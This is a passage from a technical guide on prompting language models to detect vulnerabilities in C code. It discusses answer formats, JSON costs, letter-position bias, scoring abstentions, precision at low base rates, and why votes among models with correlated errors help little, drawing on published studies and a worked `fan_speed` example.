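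The type of bug can't explain the whole disagreement, because Hu and colleagues found high false-positive rates for use-after-free too. The prompts probably explain some of it. Zhao's team chose one type of bug in advance, whereas a VERA record covers several types and ends in "vulnerable" if any of them is present. If a model raises a false alarm on 12% of safe functions for each of five types, independently, the chance of at least one alarm on a safe function is 1 − 0.88⁵, or about 47%. In the 64-pair test, the models rarely named the correct type, so many of their alarms were probably about other bugs.

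The models also differed under nearly identical instructions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash flagged both versions in 108 of the 200 pairs that Pinzger and colleagues tested, while Qwen 3.8 cleared both in 107. Zhao's results all come from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which Zhao also used in the coding agents Codex and Claude Code instead of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

The code included in the prompt can bias verdicts towards "unsafe" or "safe". In the VERA audit, models flagged 75% of functions that failed to release a resource, but also 73% of the safe ones. A function can look unsafe in this test because the release happens in code that the model can't see. For use-after-free, the unseen code may instead be what makes the function unsafe. But in Zhao's test, verdicts still leaned towards "safe" even with access to the whole project. Claude Code found 48% of the use-after-free bugs and flagged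 8% of the safe functions, while Codex found 32% and flagged 2%.

For `fan_speed`, the verdict depends on what the model assumes about `read_sensor`, whose code it can't see. If the prompt asks for a trace, the model can state its assumption there, and a reviewer can then check it against the code of `read_sensor`.

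## Setting the form of the answer

The first sample prompt for `fan_speed` required a one-word answer, "Yes" or "No". A script can read that answer easily, but it gives a reviewer nothing to check and can't express doubt about `read_sensor`. The table shows other answer formats for the original function, including one in JSON, a text format with named fields that programs can read.

| Form | Example | Main drawback |
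|---|---|---|
| One word | `Yes` | Contains no reasoning |
| Verdict, then reasons | `Yes. read_sensor can fail without storing a reading.` | The reasons come too late to affect the verdict |
| Reasons, then verdict | `read_sensor can fail without storing a reading. Yes.` | Longer, and a script may not find the verdict |
| JSON with fixed fields | `{"found": true, "cwe": "CWE-457"}` | A malformed or cut-off reply is unreadable |
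| List of all bugs | `["CWE-457", "CWE-252"]` | A bug the model overlooked looks the same as one it ruled out |
| Confidence score | `Yes, 85%` | The number may not match how often the model is right |
| Permitted "cannot tell" | `Cannot tell without the code of read_sensor` | A model may use it too often |

Published prompts vary just as much. *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection* (2026) allows only the two JSON fields in the table and forbids reasoning. Stoltman and colleagues required JSON that first gives the dangerous operation, the origin of its data and whether a check guards it, then the conclusion, a confidence score and the CWE number.

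### Verdict first or reasons first

A model writes from left to right, so an explanation that comes after the verdict can only justify it. Models also tend to stick to an early view even when they are free to change it. *Taxi* (2026) analysed records of AI agents investigating possible vulnerabilities and found that a position stated partway through became the final verdict 90% of the time, though some of those positions were presumably correct.

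A model asked to give its reasons first may still start with the answer. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 for a JSON reply with one field for its reasoning and one for its answer. On a task that required joining the last letters of several words, the model put the answer first in every reply in JSON mode, a setting that forces valid JSON. A script that reads fields by name would not reveal their order, so it is worth reading a few raw replies.

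Models that reason before writing their visible answer can avoid this problem. Cichoń and Dmitruk required the verdict on the first line, followed by a short justification. Of their 61 self-hosted open models, 22 usually completed a block of reasoning before that line. In 13 of those 22, right pairs outnumbered reversed ones by more than five points, compared with 2 of the other 39. One of those two, gpt-oss-20b, also reasons but returns its reasoning separately. However, most of the successful models belong to the Qwen family, so something else about those models could explain the difference.

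In the same study, Cichoń and Dmitruk also tested six of the models on C and C++ code by measuring the probability that each would answer "Yes" rather than "No" without writing any text first. They then counted how often the buggy version got the higher probability across 1,000 pairs. Random guessing would score 50%. The written verdicts are scored on the same scale, with a tie counting as half. The table's recall figures for the written verdicts are calculated from the published pair outcomes.

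| Model | Reasons before the written verdict | Recall, immediate word | Recall, written verdict | Buggy version ranked higher, immediate word | Buggy version ranked higher, written verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Yes | 100% | 38% | 55% | 52% |
| Qwen3 4B | Yes | 92% | 45% | 50% | 55% |
| Qwen3 8B | Yes | 98% | 63% | 47% | 56% |
| Qwen3 14B | Yes | 93% | 59% | 45% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 87% | 95% | 45% | 50% |
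| Gemma 2 9B | No | 90% | 68% | 51% | 50% |

The three larger Qwen models ranked pairs 5 to 12 points better when they could reason first. The models that didn't reason stayed at chance with the written verdict. But the form of the answer changed the response bias much more than the ranking. When Qwen3 1.7B had to answer immediately with one word, it said "yes" for every buggy function, compared with 38% of them when it gave a written verdict. An auditor who changes the answer format therefore has to remeasure the false-positive rate, as they would after changing the question. The two prompts also differed slightly in wording, so the format may not account for the whole shift.

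### What JSON costs

The claim that structured output makes models reason worse comes mainly from a study by Tam and colleagues. They tested five models of the time on arithmetic, letter and object-tracking puzzles, and on classification tasks such as choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases. Strict formats usually lowered scores on the puzzles. On classification, JSON mode did about as well as free text and sometimes better, perhaps because it limited the possible answers.

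In one of the largest drops that Tam and colleagues report, Claude 3 Haiku scored 87% on arithmetic problems in free text and 23% with a fixed JSON layout. Much of that drop may reflect unreadable answers, because the parser failed on 60% of the model's JSON replies. Tam and colleagues argue that parsing errors were not the main cause overall. That fits Llama 3 8B's results on the letter puzzle, where only 0.15% of JSON replies were unreadable and the score still fell by 38 points.

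*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) separated the effect of JSON from the effect of longer instructions, using 100 hard competition mathematics problems. Fan compared a short prompt with instructions to reason step by step and a long prompt with instructions to give a fixed set of items, such as known values, approach and checked steps, in either ordinary prose or JSON fields.

| Form of the reply | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini |
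|---|---|---|---|
| Free reasoning | 89.3% | 88.7% | 62.3% |
| Fixed items in prose | 89.0% | 80.7% | 53.7% |
| Fixed items in JSON | 88.7% | 52.5% | 34.3% |

Answering in JSON didn't change Sonnet's score but lowered Haiku's by 36 points. Most of Haiku's drop occurred because replies were limited to 2,048 tokens, and 49% of its JSON replies hit that limit before they were complete. Raising the limit to 8,192 brought its score back to 84%. GPT-4o mini never hit the limit but still lost 28 points. Fan's explanation is that a model near the limit of its ability can't manage the problem and the format at the same time.

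Letting the model reason freely before filling in the JSON recovered most of the loss. In a separate set of runs, this raised Haiku from 54% to 82% and GPT-4o mini from 37% to 57%, closing 80% and 87% of the gap with free reasoning. Leaving out the reasoning can be worse than using a long form. GPT-4o scored 17% when the JSON held only an answer, and 59% when it also had one field for reasoning.

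Sonnet's result is less reliable than it appears in the table. When Fan later reran the long JSON prompt, Sonnet scored only 60% and 63%. Fan attributes this to a change in the provider's system, but Sonnet's scores with the other formats stayed stable.

*The Format Tax* (2026) reports a similar split between models. Structured output lowered accuracy for most open-weight models but barely lowered it for recent closed ones. Most of the loss came from asking for the format in the prompt, and little came from software that blocks invalid tokens. Fan found a possible exception in Claude Opus 4.7, whose accuracy fell from 96% to 91% on another set of competition problems. The two formats gave different results on only 13 problems, so the gap could be due to chance. It narrowed to about two points when the model could reason privately first.

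There is also evidence that requiring a particular format does not generally make answers less accurate. Fan cites work by Yuan and colleagues (2026) that found no causal effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) tested whether an emotional story could change a model's decision on a loan, a grade appeal or a patient's priority when the rules made the story irrelevant. The story had almost no effect, whether the model replied in full JSON, shorter JSON or free text. They did not test whether one format gave more accurate decisions than another, so their study is only partly relevant here.

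None of these format studies tested C code. JSON might suit a verdict on `fan_speed` because the verdict is a classification, but it might not suit the several steps of reasoning needed to reach it. Task difficulty also matters. JSON made no measurable difference on a set of problems so hard that Opus 4.7 solved only 29% of them, and models that score near chance on vulnerable/patched pairs may likewise have little accuracy to lose.

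Reasoning first and formatting afterwards costs little, so it is a sensible default. The prompt for `fan_speed` could end like this:

```text
First trace the variable in plain text. Then finish with one line of
JSON, using these fields in this order:
  "path":     the path on which the variable is used while unset, or ""
  "missing":  any code you would need to see in order to decide, or ""
  "verdict":  "yes", "no" or "cannot tell"
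```

This is much shorter than the structured record that the VERA system checks. The `path` field is for the evidence a reviewer most needs. In *Taxi*, "vulnerable" verdicts that showed how an attacker's input could reach the flagged code were right 18% of the time, while those that only pointed to a risky pattern were right 9% of the time. The difference can help reviewers decide which reports to read first, but more than four out of five reports with a path were still wrong. The agents weren't required to give a path. A model that must fill in the field may invent one, which would make the presence of a path a weaker sign that the verdict is right.

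### When the model prefers the letter A

Some prompts ask for a letter instead of a word, with A for "yes" and B for "no". A model may favour one letter regardless of what it stands for. In *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026) measured this by swapping the letters without changing the question. The table shows how far the probability of the same answer moved on average.

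| Model | Average change after the swap |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 23.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.6 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.0 points |

These are small, older models, and the questions tested general knowledge and reading comprehension. A stronger model may have less of a preference, but the test is easy to repeat on code.

Plaud and colleagues dealt with the problem by randomly assigning meanings to the letters for each question. The preference then pushes some answers towards "yes" and others towards "no", and largely cancels out over a large test. It doesn't cancel out for a single function, so an auditor checking one has to ask twice, once with each assignment, and combine the answers.

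Suppose the model gives "yes" for `fan_speed` a probability of 70% when "yes" is A, and 40% when "yes" is B. The natural way to combine them is to average the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because a constant preference for A adds a fixed amount to one and subtracts the same amount from the other:

- "Yes" as A: ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85.
- "Yes" as B: ln(0.40 / 0.60) = −0.41.
- Average: 0.22, which corresponds to a probability of about 55%.

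Many services show only the chosen letter. In this example both replies would be A, meaning "yes" the first time and "no" the second, so the auditor should treat the function as undecided. A test on pairs should use the same assignment of letters to answers for both versions of a function. Otherwise a model that always picks A would appear to tell some of the versions apart.

A model can also prefer the word "Yes" or "No" itself, but swapping what the two words mean requires inverting the question, and Hinrichs and colleagues found that inversion alone changes many verdicts. With letters, the meanings can be swapped without changing the question.

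### Confidence scores and an adjustable threshold

If the model gives a score instead of a bare verdict, the auditor can rank the functions, read the most suspicious ones first, and stop when time runs out. The simplest way to get a score is to ask for a percentage along with the verdict, but the percentage can't always be extracted from the reply. Plaud and colleagues could not extract one from about 5 to 7% of replies by Llama and Mistral, although Qwen and Gemma almost always gave one.

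A second method uses the model's own probabilities for the two answers. Some services hide these but let the user add a constant to the score of a chosen token before the model picks its answer. That is enough to set the threshold directly. To get a "yes" only when its probability is at least *t*, the user adds this amount to the score for "yes":

−ln(t / (1 − t))

For a threshold of 80%, the amount is −ln 4, or about −1.39. Plaud and colleagues checked the method on 4,000 queries, and the model's answer matched its hidden probability every time. Unlike a warning about missed bugs, the method moves the threshold by a known amount. However, it applies only to the answer token, so it can't correct a conclusion the model has already reached in written reasoning.

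### One list or many questions

A single prompt asking for every bug in a file can replace a separate prompt for each type, but the model's list may be incomplete. Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Single Bugs* with files of 7,500 to 10,000 tokens. They had Qwen2.5 32B rewrite clean files to add one, three, five or nine types of bug, with 1,000 files at each level for each of four programming languages. The models under test received definitions of 25 common types and had to return only a JSON list of the CWE numbers present.

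These are the results on C for Llama 3.3 70B, one of the two strongest models on C. The third column is calculated from recall.

| Bugs in the file | Recall | Average number found | Files with a complete and correct list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 0.9 | 94% |
| 3 | 62% | 1.9 | 34% |
| 5 | 54% | 2.7 | 16% |
| 9 | 46% | 4.2 | 5% |

The lists grew longer as the number of bugs rose, but not nearly enough to include them all. With nine bugs, only 5% of the lists were complete. About 60% would have been if each bug had the same 94% chance of detection as a single bug, independently of the others. GPT-4o mini's recall fell further, from 90% to 30%. Pushkar and colleagues call this decline count bias and describe the models as giving up after finding a few bugs.

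In 2026 the same group, Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues, released the test as a benchmark. *MultiVulnBench* reports results on 20,000 files, including files with no added bugs. At nine bugs per file, the share of complete lists fell below 10% for every model and language.

Several features of the test make the size of the drop uncertain. If the rewriting model left out some of the bugs it was supposed to add, a correct list would count as incomplete. Gupta and colleagues also warn that files at some levels contained too narrow a mix of bug types, which inflated scores. If that affected the files with one bug, the measured drop from one bug to three would be too large. Precision was near-perfect, far better than models manage on real functions, which also calls for caution. The preprint's figures for Mistral on Python are identical to its figures for C, so at least one set must be wrong. All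 five models date from 2024 or 2025.

Both papers show that an auditor shouldn't read a missing entry in a list as a "no". If the model lists only CWE-252 (unchecked return value) for `fan_speed`, it may have checked the uninitialised read and ruled it out, or it may never have checked it. The papers don't show that separate questions would find more bugs, because neither compared them with a list on the same files.

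Formats that allow only one entry have the same problem. The template that Nie and colleagues used for VulnLLM-R requires a yes-or-no judgement and, if the answer is "yes", the single most probable CWE number. If a function has both an overflow and an uninitialised read, the model has to leave one out.

Asking about each bug type in a separate question adds false alarms with every type, and 25 types take 25 queries per function. A reasonable compromise is to give the model a short, fixed list of named types and require a verdict on each, so that any omission is visible. No study here has measured how well this works.

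Showing the model less code at a time may also help. *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (2025) found that models were more likely to miss a bug in a larger file or near the end of a file. Splitting files into pieces could improve detection for some types of bug, though a piece may then lack a helper function needed to judge whether the code has a bug.

A prompt for a list can also set the price of a mistake. The one in *CASTLE* (2025), a test on C programs, promises five points for each vulnerability found and takes one away for false reports. If each false report costs a point, a model that follows the incentive should list any bug whose probability *p* satisfies

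5p − (1 − p) > 0, so p > 1/6.

This deliberately encourages many false alarms. An auditor who copies such a prompt should choose the numbers based on how much work it really takes to read a false report.

### Replies without a usable verdict

Every format produces some replies that a script can't read. In *CASTLE*, models with fewer than six billion parameters often failed to write well-formed JSON. *How Far Have We Gone in Vulnerability Detection Using Large Language Models* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used solved examples mainly to make older models answer in a fixed form, and marked replies in any other form as invalid.

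Current models fail for more mundane reasons, such as a low token limit or a script that misreads the reply. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, GPT-5.2 gave no verdict line in 19.3% of Cichoń and Dmitruk's samples. The share fell to 0.6% with 4,096 tokens and to zero with 32,768. DeepSeek-R1 needed the largest limit to get below 1%. Ministral 3 8B often put the word "vulnerable" in bold, and the script missed the verdict for 14% of the functions because it couldn't handle the asterisks. A more tolerant script read nearly all of these verdicts, which raised the share of pairs the model got right from 8.3% to 11.4% on the same replies. A script that searches only for "vulnerable" can make the opposite mistake, because it also matches "not vulnerable".

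Another language model can read the replies instead. Cichoń and Dmitruk tried this and found that it usually made little difference, with a median change of 0.1 points in pairs right. But when a reply contained no verdict, the three open models used as readers almost always supplied one anyway, and Grok 4.3, in the same role, returned "not vulnerable" for all 86 empty replies. It is safer to have a script look for the verdict and record a failure when it finds none.

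"Cannot tell" can be the correct answer. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) argues that even human experts can't reliably judge a function without its full context. `fan_speed` without the helper's code is an example. But allowing this answer makes the score depend on how the tester handles abstentions.

Here are invented results for 100 vulnerable/patched pairs.

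| Reply | Buggy versions | Patched versions |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60 | 30 |
| No | 20 | 45 |
| Cannot tell | 12 | 20 |
| Unreadable | 8 | 5 |

A tester could treat the last two rows in at least four ways.

| Treatment | Recall | False-positive rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 60 / 80 = 75% | 30 / 75 = 40% | 35 points |
| Count them as "no" | 60 / 100 = 60% | 30 / 100 = 30% | 30 points |
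| Count them as "yes" | 80 / 100 = 80% | 55 / 100 = 55% | 25 points |
| Count them as wrong | 60 / 100 = 60% | 55 / 100 = 55% | 5 points |

The same set of replies can make the model look fairly good or almost useless, depending on how replies without a verdict are scored. Leaving them out gives the best score here, but it can reward a model that answers only the easy cases. A model that judged ten obvious functions correctly and abstained on the other 190 would score 100%. Any score that leaves out replies should therefore be reported with the share of functions that received a verdict, which here is 155 of 200, or 78%.

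In an audit, the 13 unreadable replies call for a better script or a second run with a higher token limit, while the 32 abstentions call for showing the model the code named in the `missing` field. Suppose the first step produces 6 "yes" and 2 "no" verdicts on the buggy versions, and 2 "yes" and 3 "no" on the patched ones. Suppose also that, with the missing code, the model flags 10 of the 12 buggy versions and 4 of the 20 patched versions on which it had abstained. Recall is then (60 + 6 + 10) / 100, or 76%, and the false-positive rate is (30 + 2 + 4) / 100, or 36%. Every function now has a verdict, so the 40-point difference no longer depends on how the tester counts missing answers.

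## What the error rates mean when most code is safe

Half of the functions in a test on vulnerable/patched pairs are buggy, but the share in a real program is far smaller. With the same recall and false-positive rate, a much larger share of the reports on a real program will be false alarms.

### An audit of 10,000 functions

Suppose 20 of a program's 10,000 functions contain a certain type of bug, a base rate of 0.2%. An auditor asks a model about every function. The model has a recall of 56% and a false-positive rate of 38%, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on use-after-free pairs.

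| | Model answers "yes" | Model answers "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function contains the bug | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| Function does not | 3,792 | 6,188 | 9,980 |
| Total | 3,803 | 6,197 | 10,000 |

The auditor gets about 3,800 alarms, of which 11 are real, so precision is about 0.3%. On a test set where half the samples were buggy, the same model would have a precision of 60%.

The calculation is easier to reuse in terms of odds. With *b* for the base rate:

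odds that a "yes" is right = *b* / (1 − *b*) × recall / false-positive rate

After a "yes" from this model, the odds of a bug are 1/499 × 0.56/0.38, or about 1 to 339. The "yes" multiplies the odds by 1.47, which is far too little to make a bug likely when the odds start at 1 to 499.

For half of the alarms to be real, the odds have to be even, which requires

false-positive rate = recall × *b* / (1 − *b*) = 56% × 1/499 ≈ 0.11%.

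The model could then flag only one safe function in about 890, or 0.11%. Even with perfect recall, the limit would rise only to 0.2%. None of the rates reported so far is close to that low. The next table applies some of the better ones to the same program.

| Source of the rates | Recall | False-positive rate | Bugs found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 at extra-high effort, PrimeVul pairs | 94% | 54% | 19 | 5,389 | 0.3% |
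| Claude Sonnet 3.7 with BugStone's rule | 89% | 8% | 18 | 798 | 2% |
| Codex running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, use-after-free | 32% | 2% | 6 | 200 | 3% |

Most of these false-positive rates come from patched functions, so they may overestimate the rate for ordinary code. A patched function usually looks as risky as the buggy version, while many functions in a real program do nothing risky. If half of the 9,980 safe functions are so simple that the model always clears them, and it flags 38% of the rest, the false-positive rate falls to 19% and precision doubles to 0.6%.

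Most of the safe functions in the Lund thesis on PrimeVul were not patched twins, so its results give some idea of the size of the effect. GPT-5.4 had a recall of 74% and a false-positive rate of 33% in that test, which would give a precision of 0.4% in this audit. Even cutting the original false-positive rate tenfold, to 3.8%, would leave 97% of the alarms false.

Some systems built on language models have far better reported precision. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes Anthropic's scan of 281 open-source projects, which produced 23,019 candidates. Outside firms reviewed 1,900 of them and found that 90.8% were real. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) ran 24 combinations of model and agent software on a TypeScript project. Between 5.5% and 34.5% of the security reports were false positives,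 depending on the combination.

These figures are consistent with the calculation. An agent that searches a project reports only the findings it selects, often after checking them, whereas the auditor above must give a verdict on every function. The agents could also report any kind of flaw, which raises the base rate. Galea Curmi and Wilde's agents examined only about 150 files and together found 265 confirmed security flaws.

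### Hours of reading and bugs left behind

If a reviewer needs 15 minutes per alarm and always recognises a real bug, reading the 3,800 alarms takes about 950 hours, roughly half a working year, or 85 hours per bug found. Reading all 10,000 functions at the same rate without a model would take 2,500 hours and find all 20 bugs, at 125 hours each. The model therefore saves time per bug, but a real reviewer who has just rejected 300 alarms in a row may well reject the next one even if it is correct.

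Human review is already the bottleneck for much more precise systems. By late May 2026, 21,119 of the candidates in Anthropic's scan had received no outside review, which the company attributed to a shortage of reviewers.

A wrong "no" does harm only when people act on it. A function that the model clears has a 0.14% chance of containing the bug, compared with 0.2% before the audit, so the verdict provides almost no reassurance. If the team then fuzzes only the flagged functions, it is less likely to find the nine missed bugs than if it had never run the audit.

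*Recall Without Discrimination* (2026) tested a detector made of cooperating agents, which wrongly flagged 86 of 102 fixed samples, or about 84%. Its published precision and F1 imply a recall of about 83%, so it flagged fixed code about as often as vulnerable code. The paper argues that a detector should favour recall because a missed vulnerability may cause a breach, while a false alarm only takes up an engineer's time. That reasoning is sound for a single function, but it can't justify a detector that doesn't separate vulnerable code from fixed code.

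In the worked example, a weak detector affects the decision only in a narrow range, when finding a bug is worth between 85 and about 176 hours of work. Reading the flagged functions takes 85 hours per bug, and reading the cleared ones takes about 176 (6,196 functions at 15 minutes each, for 8.8 bugs). If a bug is worth 500 hours, as a remotely exploitable one easily might be, the auditor should read everything and use the model's verdicts only to decide where to start.

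### Several answers, if they were independent

One remedy is to ask several times, or ask several models, and combine the answers. Suppose three answers each have the original rates and their errors are independent, meaning that one wrong answer about a function doesn't make another more likely.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Recall | False-positive rate | Bugs found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
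| One answer | 56% | 38% | 11 | 3,792 | 0.29% |
| All three say "yes" | 18% | 5% | 4 | 548 | 0.64% |
| At least two say "yes" | 59% | 32% | 12 | 3,228 | 0.36% |
| Any one says "yes" | 91% | 76% | 18 | 7,602 | 0.24% |

Requiring all three answers to be "yes" cubes each rate (0.56³ and 0.38³), which removes most of the false alarms but also most of the correct detections. Accepting any "yes" catches more bugs and raises more false alarms, and each of its rates is one minus the cubed chance of a "no". Majority voting improves both rates a little.

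Increasing the number of answers would help much more. With 100 independent answers and an alarm only when at least 54 are "yes", recall would be about 69% and the false-positive rate about 0.1%, so more than half of the alarms would be real. Repetition alone would make a weak detector usable, but only if the errors were independent.

### Six models with the same errors

In Hu and colleagues' VERA audit of 1,468 functions, all six models flagged the same 103 safe functions and missed the same 37 buggy ones.

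Chance can't plausibly explain this. The functions came from pairs, so about half of them, or 734, were safe, and all six models flagged the same 14% of those. If the models erred independently, their false-positive rates would have to average at least 72% to produce that overlap, since 0.72⁶ is about 0.14. They would also have to miss at least 61% of the buggy functions on average for all six to miss the same 5%. Models with those error rates would be right only about a third of the time, well below the half expected from guessing.

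Shared errors limit what any vote can achieve. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models on general questions, points out that if every model gets a question wrong, no rule for choosing among their answers can get it right. Hu's six models all got 140 functions wrong, so no vote among them could exceed about 90% accuracy. The limit on false alarms is more serious. If all six models answered "yes" for 14% of the safe functions in the 10,000-function program, even the strictest rule, which requires a unanimous "yes", would raise about 1,400 false alarms. Precision could not exceed 1.4%, even if the rule caught all 20 bugs. If the six models' errors were independent, each with a 38% false-alarm rate, the same rule would raise only 30 false alarms.

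Hu and colleagues attribute the shared false alarms to pattern matching, in which the models react to code that looks vulnerable and then make up a trace to support the verdict. VERA found a reasoning error in 98% of the records for those 103 functions, and in 82% the verdict didn't fit the rest of the record, compared with roughly 60% across all records. Reasoning errors were so common across all records that the 98% does little to distinguish these functions. Missing code, such as the release of a resource, could also lead every model to the same mistake.

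Models also make similar errors outside code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The 60% doesn't apply directly to yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer, but the result is a reason to doubt that verdicts from three leading companies' models are independent.

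The measured gains from voting in vulnerability detection are correspondingly small. *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble* (2026) trained three detectors, one on source code, one on syntax trees and one on control-flow graphs. A two-out-of-three vote was 75% accurate, about two points better than the source-code detector alone. If the three detectors had each been 73% accurate and made independent errors, the vote would have been 82% accurate.

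*Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2025) combined the verdicts of ten older open models on Linux kernel code and flagged code as vulnerable only when 70% of the models agreed. The table shows how many verdicts the combination and three of its models got right.

| | Vulnerable code flagged | Patched code cleared | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 286 | 17 | 303 |
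| Llama 3 70B | 88 | 210 | 298 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 146 | 174 | 320 |
| Ten models, 70% agreement | 179 | 136 | 315 |

The vote landed between the extremes. Its total was 9 above the average of its members, but Gemma 2 27B alone did better. The vote mostly averaged the models' response biases. The paper reports accuracy 10 to 12% above the average model, but these counts don't show that gain.

### Asking the same model again

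The same model can give different answers when a question is repeated, even though every answer comes from the same parameters. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) ran each of its models three times on web plugins, and none gave consistent results.

The most detailed measurement is in *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026), which describes a successor to BugStone. They scanned Pillow, an image library for Python, ten times with GPT-5 mini. Each scan gave the model the same 8,115 pieces of code, along with a rule about the mistake to look for. The model gave the same verdict all ten times for 93% of the pieces, mostly "no". The reports varied more, with each scan producing between 125 and 147. The ten scans together produced 243 different reports, of which 56 appeared in every scan and 55 in only one.

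Repeating the scan produces more reports, but each extra scan adds fewer new ones. Three scans recovered 76% of the 243 reports on average, and five recovered 86%. But Wu's team did not confirm these reports by running the code, and a longer list does not necessarily mean higher recall. Of 21 vulnerabilities that Pillow's developers later disclosed, only five were among the candidates given to the model, so repeated scans could not have found the other 16. A typical scan reported one of the five, and the ten scans together reported four.

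A stable answer isn't necessarily right either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) sampled 50 answers to each of a set of graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model and the questions weren't about code, but the security company Snyk found the same thing in code on a small scale.

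### Snyk's repeated scans

Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, had Claude models scan ten small JavaScript applications, running each of five combinations of model and effort setting five times per application. They compared the reports with 44 findings from Snyk Code, Snyk's own static analyser.

| | Different reports | In all five runs | In only one run |
|---|---|---|---|
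| Matched a Snyk Code finding | 158 | 134 (85%) | – |
| Did not match | 161 | 22 (14%) | 80 (50%) |

False alarms can recur as consistently as real bugs, so an auditor can't separate them by keeping whatever appears five times. In one application in the study, a function named `dbQuery` receives text that looks like a database command, but it only logs the text and returns an empty list. All 25 runs reported an SQL injection, a flaw that lets an outsider's input change a database command, although no database was involved. In another application, all 25 runs reported an SQL injection that Snyk Code had missed and that was probably real.

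The scoring may also exaggerate the contrast in the table. A report matched a Snyk Code finding if it named the same type of flaw anywhere in the application. Unmatched reports, however, counted as different if their line numbers differed, so a model that described the same problem at a different line in each of two runs produced two one-off reports.

Snyk sells the analyser that supplied the reference list, and the study's conclusion that teams should combine models with static analysis suits its business. Snyk (2026) acknowledges that Snyk Code's score of 100% only means that the tool reproduced its own findings, and proposes an independent reference list for later versions. Until that list exists, the counts are better evidence of how much reports vary than of how often they are right.

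### Echo's three models

*AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a comparison by Echo, a software supply-chain company. Echo gave Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 the same tools and had them look for vulnerabilities in three open-source projects. The models made 446 reports. After Echo removed duplicates, false positives, unreachable code and documented behaviour, 121 distinct issues remained. Of these, one was found by all three models, 20 by two models and 100 by a single model.

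The counts are close to what independent searches would produce, although they look like the opposite of Hu's result. Suppose the projects contain *N* issues and each model finds any given one with probability *p*.

- Issues that exactly one model finds: 3*p*(1 − *p*)²*N* = 100.
- Issues that exactly two models find: 3*p*²(1 − *p*)*N* = 20.
- Dividing the second by the first: *p* / (1 − *p*) = 0.2, so *p* = 1/6 and *N* = 288.
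- Issues that all three should find: *p*³*N* ≈ 1.3.

Echo counted one. The fit could be a coincidence, since real issues differ in difficulty and the models differ in skill. If it is roughly right, about 167 issues remain that no model found, and the lack of a report is very weak evidence that the code is safe.

Galea Curmi and Wilde found more overlap between models. Only 14% of their 265 flaws were found by a single model, although even the best combination of model and software found only 60% of the total in two runs. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because 24 searchers have many more chances to find the same flaw. With 24 models like Echo's, the arithmetic above implies that only about 6% of the issues would be found by a single model.

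Echo also has a commercial interest, and its co-founder used the result to stress how much validation and patching remains after a scan. Echo hasn't named the projects because their maintainers are still dealing with the reports, so outsiders can't check the counts. Still, its figures suggest that auditors shouldn't rely on the models to rate the severity of their own findings. The models rated 45% of the findings High or Critical, and only 26% kept such a rating after validation. GLM-5.3 rated one issue Critical, Mythos rated it High and GPT-5.6 Sol classed it as documented behaviour, but testing put its severity at Low.

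### Why models share alarms but not finds

Some of the difference between Hu's result and Echo's comes from the task. Hu's models all judged the same short pieces of code, while Echo's searched whole projects and chose what to examine, so a model that didn't report an issue may never have read the relevant function. Wu's scans of Pillow, in which GPT-5.5 and GPT-5 mini judged the same 8,115 candidates, support this explanation. A single GPT-5 mini scan covered 78% of GPT-5.5's reports, and two GPT-5 mini scans overlapped by 79%. When the candidates were fixed, switching models changed the reports about as much as running the same model again.

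Echo also removed the false positives before counting the overlap, so its three models could have shared dozens of them without the published figures showing it.

The rest probably comes from how many things a model has to get right. A false alarm may need only one conspicuous feature, such as a string that looks like a database command. If each of three models flags that feature 95% of the time, all three will flag it in 86% of cases. To find a subtle bug, a model may have to open the right file, notice a missing check, follow a value into another function and recognise the consequence. If each step succeeds 64% of the time, a model finds the bug about one time in six, and all three models find it about one time in 200. These probabilities are invented, but they show how models can agree on a false alarm yet seldom find the same real bugs.

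On this view, models agree mainly on what is conspicuous. That would also explain why most of the reports that matched Snyk Code's findings were so stable, since the models did best on familiar flaws such as hard-coded passwords. An auditor who keeps only unanimous reports will therefore tend to keep the conspicuous bugs and false alarms, and lose the subtle bugs that a reviewer was least likely to find alone. Extra models are more useful for adding places to look than for confirming another model's reports.

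With helper B, a vote among models would mislead on the original `fan_speed`. The code contains no uninitialised read, but the caller ignores a return value and declares a variable without an initial value, which is what this bug usually looks like. Six models given only the caller might all answer "yes" for that reason, and their agreement would provide no evidence about what `read_sensor` does.

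## From single verdicts to a security audit

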